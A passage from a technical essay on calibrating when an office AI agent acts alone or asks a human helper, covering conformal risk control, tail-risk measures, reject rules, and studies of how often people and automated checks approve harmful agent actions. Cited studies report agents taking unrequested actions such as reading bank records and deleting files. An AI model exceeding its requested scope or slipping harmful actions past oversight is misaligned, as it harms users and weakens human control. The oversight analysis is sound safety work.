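Both counts assume that the agent causes no severe harm in the calibration cases at the chosen threshold. If it causes severe harm in one case, a target of 0.1% requires 1,999 cases for a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets, and about 4,740 for one that holds with 95% confidence.

The extra cases protect against an unlucky calibration set. Suppose the company has 999 cases, the confidence scores have no ties, and the company sets the threshold at the score of the most confident severe mistake. If severe mistakes are common enough at low confidence, the true frequency of severe harm at that threshold will be above 0.1% for about 37% of calibration sets and above 0.3% for about 5%.

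Rare groups often have too few cases to meet these minimums. Li and Yu also tested whether their method sent fewer than 5% of patients with squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, to routine follow-up. The method made no such error on the 42 patients with this cancer in the calibration data, but a single test with δ = 0.05 would have needed 59 patients without an error. Because Li and Yu tested many policies and groups at once, their correction raised the upper limit on the error rate to 21.6% and the number of error-free patients needed to about 200. None of their three data sets had enough severe cases to certify an error rate of 1%.

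### A separate limit on severe harm

The company can limit severe harm directly by defining a second loss, which is 1 if the agent acts and does severe harm and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the severe-harm frequency. If k(λ) is the number of severe harms in the calibration cases at threshold λ, conformal risk control takes the lowest threshold for which

(k(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ p.

The company then calibrates the expected loss as before and uses the higher of the two thresholds. This satisfies both limits because neither loss increases as the threshold rises.

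With 1,000 cases and a limit of 0.2%, the rule allows one severe harm. Of the four thresholds in the office example, 0.90 is the lowest that passes, while the limit on expected loss alone selected 0.85. The company therefore uses 0.90, and the agent asks for help 440 times per 1,000 cases instead of 320. A limit of 0.1% allows no severe harm, which raises the threshold to 0.95 and the number of requests to 590.

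A separate limit of 0.5% on severe harm would have no effect, because any threshold that passes the rule for expected loss already meets it. Such a threshold satisfies 100k + 100 ≤ 0.5(n + 1), and dividing both sides by 100(n + 1) gives (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.5%, which is the separate rule with p = 0.5%. A separate limit matters only when it is stricter than α/w.

Setting separate limits also wastes less of the data than a larger weight does. With a weight of 500, the rule for expected loss adds 500 points to the total loss over 1,000 cases and compares the result with 500.5. A single memo sent in the wrong draft would add a whole point, so a threshold would pass only if the agent did no harm of any kind in the calibration cases. All four thresholds would fail. With separate limits, the 0.95 threshold passes despite its three serious and 12 minor harms.

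The separate limit can also reduce labelling. Suppose severe harm is possible in only 5% of the office's cases, such as large payments and messages containing medical records, and software can identify these reliably. An overall limit of 0.1% is then the same as a limit of 2% among the risky cases. Certifying that limit takes 49 risky cases if the guarantee only has to hold on average over calibration sets, or 149 if it has to hold with 95% confidence. The company still has to go through about 1,000 or 3,000 cases to find that many, but labellers only need to check the risky ones for severe harm. If the software overlooks some kinds of risky case, the guarantee doesn't cover them.

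### From rates to counts

A frequency of 0.1% sounds small, but an office agent may take 1,000 actions in a few weeks. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one severe harm in N of them is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

For f = 0.1% and N = 1,000, the chance of at least one severe harm is 63% if harms are independent. Harms with a shared cause tend to occur together, which can make a month without severe harm more likely but a bad month worse.

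The company might instead want at most a 5% chance of any severe harm in the next 1,000 cases. Severe harm would then have to occur in at most about 0.005% of cases, and certifying that with 95% confidence would take about 58,400 calibration cases without severe harm. The company would need about 58 calibration cases for every future case, so it is unlikely to get this assurance from calibration data alone.

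Wide use makes the problem worse. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times. Its examples of such failures include deleting a production database and making an irreversible financial transaction.

### Measures of the worst cases

Finance has long used risk measures based only on the worst outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) at 99% is the smallest loss that at least 99% of cases do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 99% is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

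At a threshold of 0.85, the office agent's 1,000 calibration cases include two severe harms, ten serious ones and 41 minor ones. VaR at 95% is 1 point, VaR at 99% is 10 and VaR at 99.9% is 100. The worst 1% of cases are the two severe harms and eight of the serious ones, so CVaR at 99% is (200 + 80)/10 = 28 points.

For the office agent, a limit on VaR amounts to a limit on how often severe harm occurs. VaR at 99.9% is below 100 exactly when severe harm occurs in at most 0.1% of cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Conformal Risk Control* that a limit on any quantile of the loss is equivalent to a limit on the expected value of a yes-or-no loss, so the usual rule can enforce a VaR limit. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond its cut-off. Whether a severe harm had a loss of 100 points or 10,000, VaR at 99% would be the same as long as such harms stayed below 1% of cases.

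CVaR does count how bad the worst cases are. If CVaR at level γ is at most c, and c is less than w, then

f ≤ (1 − γ)c/w.

A limit of 10 points on CVaR at 99% therefore keeps severe harm at or below 0.01 × 10/100 = 0.1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues left open whether a method like theirs could control CVaR without a failure probability δ. Yeh and colleagues found one, using the formula

CVaR = min over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/(1 − γ).

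The designer picks t without looking at the calibration losses, replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − γ), transforms B in the same way and applies the usual rule. For any fixed t, the expected value of the new loss is at least as large as CVaR, so limiting it also limits CVaR. The new loss is still monotone, so the proof still holds. With t = 1, a minor harm counts the same as no harm, so the limit applies only to serious and severe harm.

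CVaR still doesn't reduce the amount of data required. With a limit of 10 points at 99%, a calibration set needs at least 999 cases even if none of them involves harm, the same number as for a separate limit of 0.1%. At a threshold of 0.95, the agent's worst ten cases in 1,000 average only 3.7 points, but the rule gives 13.6 even with the best choice of t, mostly because it adds one severe harm that never happened.

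### Experiments with tail measures

Snell and colleagues developed quantile risk control to bound VaR, CVaR and related measures with a chosen confidence. They sort the calibration losses and, for each one, calculate a share of future cases that should have a loss no higher than it. With probability at least 1 − δ, all these shares hold at once. To get an upper bound, they give future cases the highest losses the shares allow, using the assumed maximum for cases that could exceed the largest observed loss. The resulting distribution bounds every such measure, so a company can change which one it reports after seeing the data.

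In the object-detection experiment, with 500 calibration images, the best version guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.419 in the worst 10% of cases. The actual average was 0.207. A cruder version guaranteed only that this average would be at most 1, the maximum possible loss.

Snell and colleagues also found that protecting against the worst cases can substantially raise the guaranteed average loss. On CIFAR-100, an image-classification data set, choosing a threshold based on CVaR instead of average loss lowered the guaranteed CVaR from 0.664 to 0.627 but raised the guaranteed average from 0.156 to 0.353. The trade-off was better on a data set of emotions in Reddit comments, where the guaranteed CVaR fell from 0.700 to 0.570 and the guaranteed average rose from 0.147 to 0.241.

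In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sought tighter bounds and tested them on toxic text. They drew 10,000 prompts and generated 40 responses to each with the language model LLaMA 2 7B. An automatic score filters the responses, and calibration sets the cut-off so that the worst response left in the set meets a limit on human-rated toxicity. The method estimates CVaR from the sorted ratings and adds a margin based on the normal distribution.

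All the methods compared kept CVaR within its limit on the test prompts. The paper's own method came closest to the limit, so it rejected fewer responses than the others, and its advantage grew as CVaR focused on a smaller share of the worst cases. A more accurate automatic score also reduced the number of responses the model had to generate. The experiment used an existing toxicity classifier in place of human raters, and a version of it retrained on biased data provided the automatic score.

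The guarantee holds only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested the method with 200 calibration cases on three tasks. It should have kept CVaR within its limit in at least 90% of trials but did so in only about 84%.

Their own method is valid for small calibration sets. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If the cases are independent draws from one source, every way of distributing a batch of future losses among these intervals is equally likely. The method gives each future loss the highest value in its interval and calculates the tail measure for the whole batch. It kept CVaR within its limit in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. On one image data set, its prediction sets averaged 3.3 labels, compared with 6.8 or more for the older methods that met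 the target.

### Prediction sets and value at risk

The ordinary prediction set is also connected to value at risk. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) consider someone who wants a guaranteed level of utility in at least 1 − α of cases, with that level as high as possible on average. They prove that this person can do no better than to choose the action with the highest worst-case utility over the possibilities in a well-designed prediction set.

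Suppose the office agent receives an invoice with a new account number. Either the supplier has changed banks or the email is a fraud. If both possibilities are in the set, the worst result of paying is severe harm, so the agent asks. It pays only if the set excludes fraud. The set contains possibilities that may be true rather than actions the agent may take, so the same set can lead to different actions when the stakes change.

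Kiyani and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with four possible actions. A rule that maximised expected utility chose to do nothing in more than 60% of COVID-19 cases. Their method brought this below 10% with α set at 2%, and average utility fell by less than 5%. On film recommendations with α at 5%, the method recommended 75% fewer films that users had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, and average utility fell by 15%.

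These are large reductions in bad decisions, but the guarantee doesn't limit the harm in the remaining fraction α of cases. With α at 1%, an action that leads to severe harm 0.9% of the time can have the same value at risk as one that never does. The company could set α at 0.1%, but the agent would then have to ask whenever fraud was conceivable if there were fewer than 999 calibration cases.

### When the data contain no severe harm

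A clean calibration set may mean that the agent is safe or only that the set is too small. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls the second possibility an empty-tail artifact. In an experiment with AI models, researchers deliberately made tools fail at random, at rates as low as 0.01%. At the three lowest rates, none of the 90 sets of up to 50 trials contained a failure, because there were too few trials to produce one.

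The same arithmetic limits every tail measure. If 0.3% of cases end in severe harm, about 5% of calibration sets of 1,000 cases will contain none. A method that guarantees 95% confidence without further assumptions must therefore allow for a severe-harm frequency of about 0.3% after 1,000 clean cases. CVaR at 99% could be 30 points, even though the agent did no harm in any of those cases. The 30 points come entirely from the weight of 100 the designer gave severe harm.

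A method that relies on the observed spread of losses can miss this. At a threshold of 0.95, Chen and colleagues' formula gives an upper bound of about 6.3 points for the office agent's CVaR at 99%. If the calibration set contained no harm, the bound would be 0, however few cases the set had. Their theorem assumes that losses vary continuously, as toxicity scores nearly do. Most of the office agent's losses are exactly 0, so the theorem doesn't apply.

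The result of Shi and colleagues is more useful. Suppose the company fixes a threshold, checks 1,000 past cases and then lets the agent handle 1,000 new ones. The worst of the 2,000 cases is as likely to be new as old, so there may be up to a 50% chance that the agent does more harm in some new case than it did in any of the old ones. With 95% confidence, at most four new cases will be worse than every old one, and only the assumed maximum limits the harm in those cases.

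Going further requires assumptions about cases nobody has seen. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to the highest calibration scores and extends it beyond them. The office could try something similar with its severe mistakes, of which three are above a confidence of 0.80, two above 0.85 and one above 0.90. With many more such data points, a fitted curve might suggest how many mistakes to expect above 0.95. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that the resulting guarantee depends on certain assumptions and holds only asymptotically. The assumption of a smooth curve is doubtful for an office agent, because a skilfully forged invoice may make the agent almost certain, and mistakes made at lower confidence would not help predict this.

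*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a similar extrapolation to predict how a model will behave over far more queries than its developers can test. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the pattern among the riskiest ones. It warns that the test set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

Another approach is to make rare failures happen more often in tests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a distribution that favours failures and then corrects for the change. If a modified model fails in one run out of ten, and each failed output is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimated failure rate is 0.1/1,000 = 0.01%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave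 the model unchanged. They pause partly written outputs and devote more of the sampling to those that seem to be heading for a failure. In their safety tests, this gave more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling.

Both methods can reveal severe harm that 1,000 ordinary runs would miss, provided that software can recognise it. They estimate how often the model produces a harmful output, but not how often the office will face a dangerous situation. If no test input contains a forged invoice, further sampling won't show how the agent handles one.

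## Pricing an unneeded help request

So far, a help request has scored 0. To judge when a question is worth asking, the designer has to assign it a loss in the same points as harm. Let c be the loss for one help request, and let h be the expected harm if the agent acts alone, given what it knows about the case.

### Chow's rule

The best rule is then to act if h is below c and ask if it is above. Chow derived this rule in 1957 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it, and analysed the resulting trade-off in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The best-known form of the rule counts every error equally. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the rule for any non-negative loss, including a harm-weighted one.

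Suppose a request counts as a loss of 0.5 points to the office. If severe harm, at 100 points, is the only danger, the agent should ask when its probability is above 0.5%. The cut-off is 5% for serious harm and 50% for minor harm.

Most of the requests this rule produces will be unneeded. If the agent asks for help in 200 cases that each have a 0.5% chance of severe harm and no other risk, about 199 of the requests will be unneeded and one will prevent 100 points of harm. The 200 requests also cost 100 points in total, so the company breaks even. If the chance were 1%, the 200 requests would prevent twice as much harm as they cost, even though 99% of them would be unneeded.

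The rule compares c with expected harm rather than confidence with λ. Say the agent is 97% sure that a large payment is genuine and 70% sure that it has attached the latest draft of a memo. The expected harm is 3 points for the payment and 0.3 for the memo, so the agent should ask about the payment and send the memo. A single confidence threshold can't do this, because any threshold that stops the payment also stops the memo.

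The office agent would therefore do better to score each case by its estimated harm. Franc and colleagues show that the score only has to rank cases in the same order as their expected loss, because the threshold can be adjusted to the score's scale. The calibration methods work unchanged with such a score.

If cases are ranked in the wrong order, the limit on harm still holds after calibration, but the agent asks for help with the wrong ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of input, much as an office agent could have separate thresholds for sending, paying and deleting.

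### Adding the cost or limiting the harm

One way to use c in calibration is to add it to the loss. An action then scores the harm it does and a request scores 0.5. In the office's 1,000 calibration cases, this gives:

| λ | Total harm | Help requests | Harm plus 0.5 per request | Extra harm per request saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | |
| 0.95 | 42 | 590 | 337 | 0.10 |
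| 0.90 | 185 | 440 | 405 | 0.95 |
| 0.85 | 341 | 320 | 501 | 1.30 |
| 0.80 | 500 | 240 | 620 | 1.99 |

The combined total is lowest at 0.95. Like the loss that limits harm per autonomous action, it isn't monotone, so the standard rule for conformal risk control doesn't apply.

Another drawback of a limit on the combined total is that savings on requests can offset additional harm. If the company hired a cheaper helper and c fell to 0.25, the requests at 0.95 would add about 148 fewer points to the total. The same limit would then allow another severe harm in every 1,000 cases.

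The alternative is to limit only harm and then make as few requests as possible. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes already does this, without setting a value for c. Franc and colleagues note that a penalty for abstaining is hard to set when it is measured in different units from the penalty for errors, as when abstaining takes an employee's time and an error leaks a diagnosis.

A company can also base the number of help requests on the helper's capacity. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) studies systems whose designers can't put a precise cost on abstaining but know how many cases people can process. If the office's helper can handle 45 requests per 100 cases, the agent should ask for help with the 45 cases where expected harm is highest.

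### The price implied by a risk limit

A company that sets a risk limit also implicitly sets a price on its helper's time. To make as few requests as possible, the agent should act alone in the cases with the lowest expected harm, adding riskier cases until the total expected harm reaches the limit. The expected harm in the last case added is the implied price of a request. The agent acts when the expected harm is below that price and asks when it is above, as it would under Chow's rule with c set to the same number.

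Franc and colleagues prove a closely related result. They compare fixing a penalty for abstaining, limiting the average loss among the cases the system accepts, and limiting the share it rejects. All three lead to a cut-off on expected loss, and only the way of finding the cut-off differs. Their risk limit averages loss over autonomous actions, whereas the office's averages it over all cases, but the budget argument gives the same kind of rule for both.

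The last column of the table shows how much harm is added for each help request the office agent avoids. With a limit of 0.5 points, conformal risk control selected a threshold of 0.85. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 avoids 120 requests and adds 156 points of harm, or 1.30 points per request avoided. The limit rules out lowering it further to 0.80, which would add 1.99 points per request avoided. The company's limit therefore implies that it will accept somewhere between 1.30 and 1.99 points of harm to avoid one request.

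At half an hour of work per point, that is 39 to 60 minutes per request. Few office questions take that long to answer. If a company counts an unneeded request as 0.5 points, or 15 minutes, the threshold of 0.85 gives a total of 501 points, slightly worse than the 500 from asking every time. The limit is too loose for that company. A limit of 0.2 would select a threshold of 0.95, which gives the lowest total.

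These rates are rough because each step between the four thresholds includes a single severe harm. Without that harm, the rate between the 0.95 and 0.90 thresholds would fall from 0.95 points per request to 0.29. The company should compare rates on older records so that it sets the limit before seeing the calibration losses.

### Estimating the cost of asking

The helper's working time is the easiest part of c to measure, but it varies widely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve each of its 18 actions spent an average of 142 seconds on the approvals, or about 8 seconds per prompt. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers took several minutes per task to direct a coding agent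 and check its work. If half an hour of the helper's time counts as one point, 8 seconds adds 0.004 points to c and ten minutes adds 0.33.

The rest of the cost is less visible. An invented estimate for the office might look like this:

| Part of the cost | Minutes per request |
|---|---|
| Reading the request and deciding | 3 |
| Getting back to the interrupted work | 5 |
| Harm from the delay to the agent's task | 2 |
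| Abandoned tasks: 5% of requests, at 100 minutes each | 5 |
| Total | 15 |

Fifteen minutes corresponds to a loss of 0.5 points for an unneeded help request. A task can also be abandoned, either because nobody answers the request or because the helper refuses an action that was fine. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve each action blocked 5.9% of the actions their tasks required.

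The price can also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejecting depends on the input. A question about a routine payment might cost 0.3 points at ten in the morning and 3 points at night, when it wakes someone up. The agent should then compare the expected harm with the price at that moment, or ask in the morning if the payment can wait.

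Each additional request also tends to cost more than the last, because requests queue. Suppose requests arrive at random and the time to handle each one is exponentially distributed with a mean of six minutes. A helper who gets five requests an hour is busy half the time, and a request waits an average of six minutes before the helper starts on it. At nine an hour, the average wait is 54 minutes. An extra request also delays those behind it, so the c in Chow's rule should be the cost of one more request at the current workload, which is higher than the average cost.

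The time spent on unneeded requests can add up, as it does with alarms in intensive care. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, cites figures showing that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms, and that as many as 85% to 99% of the alarms are false or clinically insignificant.

### When the helper misses harm

The calculation so far assumes that asking prevents the harm. Suppose instead that the helper lets through a share q of harmful actions. Asking then leaves an expected harm of qh and costs c, so the agent should act alone if

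h < c + qh, or equivalently h < c/(1 − q).

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses the same general form, defining the cost of consulting an expert as a weight times the expert's error, plus a constant.

With c at 0.5 and q at 0.3, the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.71 points. An unreliable helper is worth consulting less often, and one who approves everything is never worth consulting. Below the cut-off, the penalty for asking exceeds the harm that asking would prevent, even though acting alone is no safer than before.

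A fallible helper also puts a floor under the risk. Suppose the office agent would average H = 2 points of harm per case if it never asked. If its autonomous actions at some threshold account for A of those points, the helper reviews the remaining H − A and lets a share q through. The total risk is

A + q(H − A) = qH + (1 − q)A.

An agent that always asks has A = 0, so its risk is qH. With q = 0.3, that is 0.6 points per case, and no threshold can meet a limit of 0.5. The company needs a better agent, safeguards that reduce the harm, or a helper who misses at most a quarter of the harm, measured in points. Missing one leak of medical records does as much damage as missing 100 wrong drafts, so a q that counts every miss equally can be misleading.

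Even a good helper changes which threshold is acceptable. If q is 0.1, the floor is 0.2 points, which raises the average loss at a threshold of 0.85 from 0.34 to 0.51. That is over the limit, so the company has to raise the threshold to 0.90, where the average loss is 0.37.

Calibration needs two changes. The loss for a help request has to include any harm the helper fails to prevent, so labellers need to know how the helper would have answered. Conformal risk control also assumes that no loss exceeds α at the most cautious setting, but a leak the helper misses still has a loss of 100 even if the agent always asks. The designer can meet this condition by adding a setting that switches the agent off, provided that leaving the work undone is harmless. If no other threshold passes, the company doesn't use the agent.

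The loss remains monotone only if the helper never does worse than the agent would have done and doesn't become less careful as requests increase. Say the helper misses 10% of harm at 440 requests per 1,000 cases and 25% at 590. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 then increases the risk from 0.37 points to 0.53, because the overloaded helper misses more additional harm than the extra requests prevent. The company can't learn this from records collected at 440 requests per 1,000 cases, so it has to test the helper at the workload it plans to use.

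### How often people approve harmful actions

People approve nearly everything that coding agents ask them to approve. Anthropic's undated engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%.

These rates don't determine q, because a perfect helper would also approve 97% of the actions if only 3% were harmful. To measure q, the researchers need actions they know to be harmful.

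Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check.

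Yan's study had 113 participants who didn't work in software. Of the agent's 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The 34 people who were asked to approve each action separately allowed 96 of 238 such actions, or 40%. Some were harmless, such as an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Without that action, the share falls to 32%.

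Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 programmers each do six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The programmers fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases and missed it in the other 43 (61%). In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking a helper "are you sure?" would be a poor safeguard.

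The office's numbers show what these miss rates would mean, if they applied equally to every point of harm:

| Study | Share let through (q) | Act alone below c/(1 − q) | Risk if the agent always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 40% | 0.84 points | 0.81 points |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 61% | 1.27 points | 1.21 points |
| Anthropic | 86% | 3.68 points | 1.73 points |

None of these groups could keep the office agent within its limit of 0.5. An experienced bookkeeper checking invoices might do much better than a tester looking through someone else's code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 17%, but each group had only six or seven people.

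Careful checking takes time, which links q to c. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. If five more minutes per request lowered q from 0.6 to 0.3, they would add 0.17 points to c and prevent 0.3h, so the extra time would be worthwhile whenever h was above about 0.56. The study doesn't prove that extra time causes people to find defects, since the programmers spent some of it fixing what they had found.

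### Does asking more make people careless?

The best large-scale evidence comes from medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.6 million alerts shown to 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. Acceptance fell by another 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year.

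But acceptance of new reminders didn't decline in the months after their introduction, and clinicians who saw more patients didn't accept fewer. This suggests that too many alerts at once, and too many useless ones, reduce acceptance more than familiarity does. Because the study is observational and ignoring a reminder is often the right decision, the study measures responsiveness rather than q.

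Later work supports this. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in four. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, counted 565,413 alarms from 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital. Of these alarms, 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. Half of all oxygen readings were outside the alarm limits. They didn't measure how staff responded, but recommend longer delays before an alarm sounds and limits adapted to each baby. An office agent could likewise check an address book before asking whether an email address is right.

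The decline within a session in Anthropic's experiment is the clearest sign of fatigue among people who help AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than preference. A company that labels an action harmless because a helper approved it would therefore include the helper's mistakes in its calibration set.

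Other people stop answering altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent proceed without prompts, and in 31, the prompts had contained too little information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script doesn't show what the script will delete. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding tool start in a mode that skips permission checks. For those sessions, q is 100%, even if the designer assumed a different value.

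Reducing the number of prompts isn't sufficient either. Yan had another group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about an action beyond its task, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. The total time spent, including setting the rules, wasn't reliably lower. The 67% covers only actions for which people had chosen "ask", so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't support the idea that fewer prompts automatically make people answer more carefully.

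### Getting better answers

Changing what the helper sees may do more than changing the threshold. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs in which users approve a whole plan instead of each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its tool presents and only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Even so, a helper who reviews an agent's proposal may overlook anything outside it. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent avoided manipulative website designs more often, but that their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen.

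A second model can also review actions before a person does. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, for a q of 11%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding the average tester to the check would have lowered q from 11.0% to 10.4%. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, the check missed 17%. With q at 11% or 17%, the office agent would stay below its limit if it always asked. But the second model may make the same mistakes as the agent, and a forged invoice that fools one could fool both.

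The company can estimate q for its own helper by planting harmful requests that have no effect if approved. If it plants 11 such requests and the helper refuses them all, the company can be 95% confident that q is below 25%, since a helper who approved a quarter of harmful requests would have a 4% chance of refusing all 11. The planted requests have to resemble the agent's real mistakes and arrive during ordinary work. The estimate would be too low if the helper recognised the test or took it at nine in the morning with an empty queue.

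The effect of a warning may also wear off quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers found 50% of hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the two. The second group is small, so the difference is uncertain. If it is real, planted requests measure inattention well but do little to reduce it.

### Learning when to defer

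Chow's rule with a single q treats the helper as equally good at everything. Learning to defer, which trains the agent and its rule for asking together, drops that assumption. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier and a rejector, which determines whether to hand a case to an expert. The training data include the correct answers and samples of the expert's decisions.

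The loss is 1 if whoever decides is wrong and 0 otherwise. For an input x, the best rule is to defer when

P(expert is correct | x) ≥ P(the most likely answer is correct | x).

An uncertain classifier may therefore still decide alone if the expert would be even less reliable.

A model can't learn directly from this yes-or-no loss, because small changes to the model usually leave it unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth one. The model gets an extra output for "defer" next to its outputs for the possible answers, and all the outputs turn into probabilities that sum to 1. For a training case with correct answer y, the loss is

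−log p(y) − [1 if the expert was right, 0 if not] × log p(defer).

The first term rewards a high probability for the correct answer, and the second rewards a high probability for deferring in cases the expert got right. This loss is provably consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best rule.

For the office agent, a harm-weighted version would compare h with c + q(x)h, where q(x) is the share of harm the helper would miss in a case like x. Suppose two cases each have an expected harm of 2 points. The first is an invoice with a suspicious amount, and the accountant who answers requests misses 5% of such problems. The expected loss from asking is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 points, less than the 2 points from acting, so the agent should ask. The second is an email whose attachment may contain medical codes that the accountant doesn't recognise,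 and q(x) is 90%. The expected loss from asking the accountant is 0.5 + 1.8 = 2.3 points, more than from acting, so the agent should ask someone else.

Consistency is a much weaker guarantee than a risk limit. It doesn't limit how much harm an agent trained on 1,000 cases will do, and a rule trained to minimise average loss can allow severe harm if that means fewer help requests. The company can still combine the two methods by training the rejector on one set of cases, using its output as the score, and calibrating a threshold on other cases with a loss that includes the helper's answers.

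A trained rule also depends on the helper's accuracy staying the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The decline meant more false alarms rather than more missed cancers. The paper's method gives the rejector, which decides when to defer to the expert, a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. This method outperformed standard learning to defer on three tasks with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time.

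*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models requests as a cause of the decline. Its simulated expert improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse with every case the system hands over. The designer sets lower and upper limits on the expert's workload. During training, a penalty on requests grows whenever the system exceeds the upper limit, so the designer doesn't have to set the size of the penalty by hand. The system learns to save the expert for hard cases and, once the expert is tired, to decide some of those itself. At the same workload, it was more accurate than existing methods on the paper's image benchmarks. The fatigue curves came from the psychological literature and left out recovery during a session, so a company would have to measure how its own helper's accuracy changes over a day before it could rely on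 such a penalty.

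## Long tasks and changing conditions

The limits so far apply to one action at a time, but most office tasks take many actions. Closing the month's accounts might take 20, from collecting invoices to filing a report. If each action has a 0.1% chance of severe harm, the chance of at least one severe harm during the task can be as high as 20 × 0.1% = 2%.

This sum is an upper bound. If the actions were independent, the chance of at least one severe harm in a task would be 1 − 0.999²⁰ = 1.98%. If severe harms always happened together in the same few tasks, it could be as low as 0.1%. Expected losses add up exactly, whether or not the actions are independent. A limit of 0.5 points per action therefore allows an expected loss of 10 points per 20-action task, and severe harm in as many as one task in ten.

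The company could divide its limit among the actions. If it allows severe harm in 0.1% of tasks, each action would get a limit of 0.005%, which requires at least 19,999 calibration cases. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, warns that such strict limits make a system ask for help far more often than necessary. Li studied language models that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. On one of two data sets, inputs that were hard for the first stage tended to be hard for the second too, so errors overlapped. With a large enough audit, checking both stages together gave a bound 13.7% tighter than adding up their separate limits. Combining separate certificates with an estimate of the overlap gave a bound only 0.6% tighter.

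### Calibrating on whole tasks

The company can instead treat a whole task as one case. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this for agents that look up documents and call software tools. The steps within a task can depend on one another in any way, because only the tasks have to be exchangeable. But 1,000 actions from 50 tasks then count as only 50 cases.

The loss for a task can be its worst harm or its total harm:

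| Loss for a 20-action task | Score for three double payments | Maximum loss (B) | Tasks needed for a limit of 0.5 |
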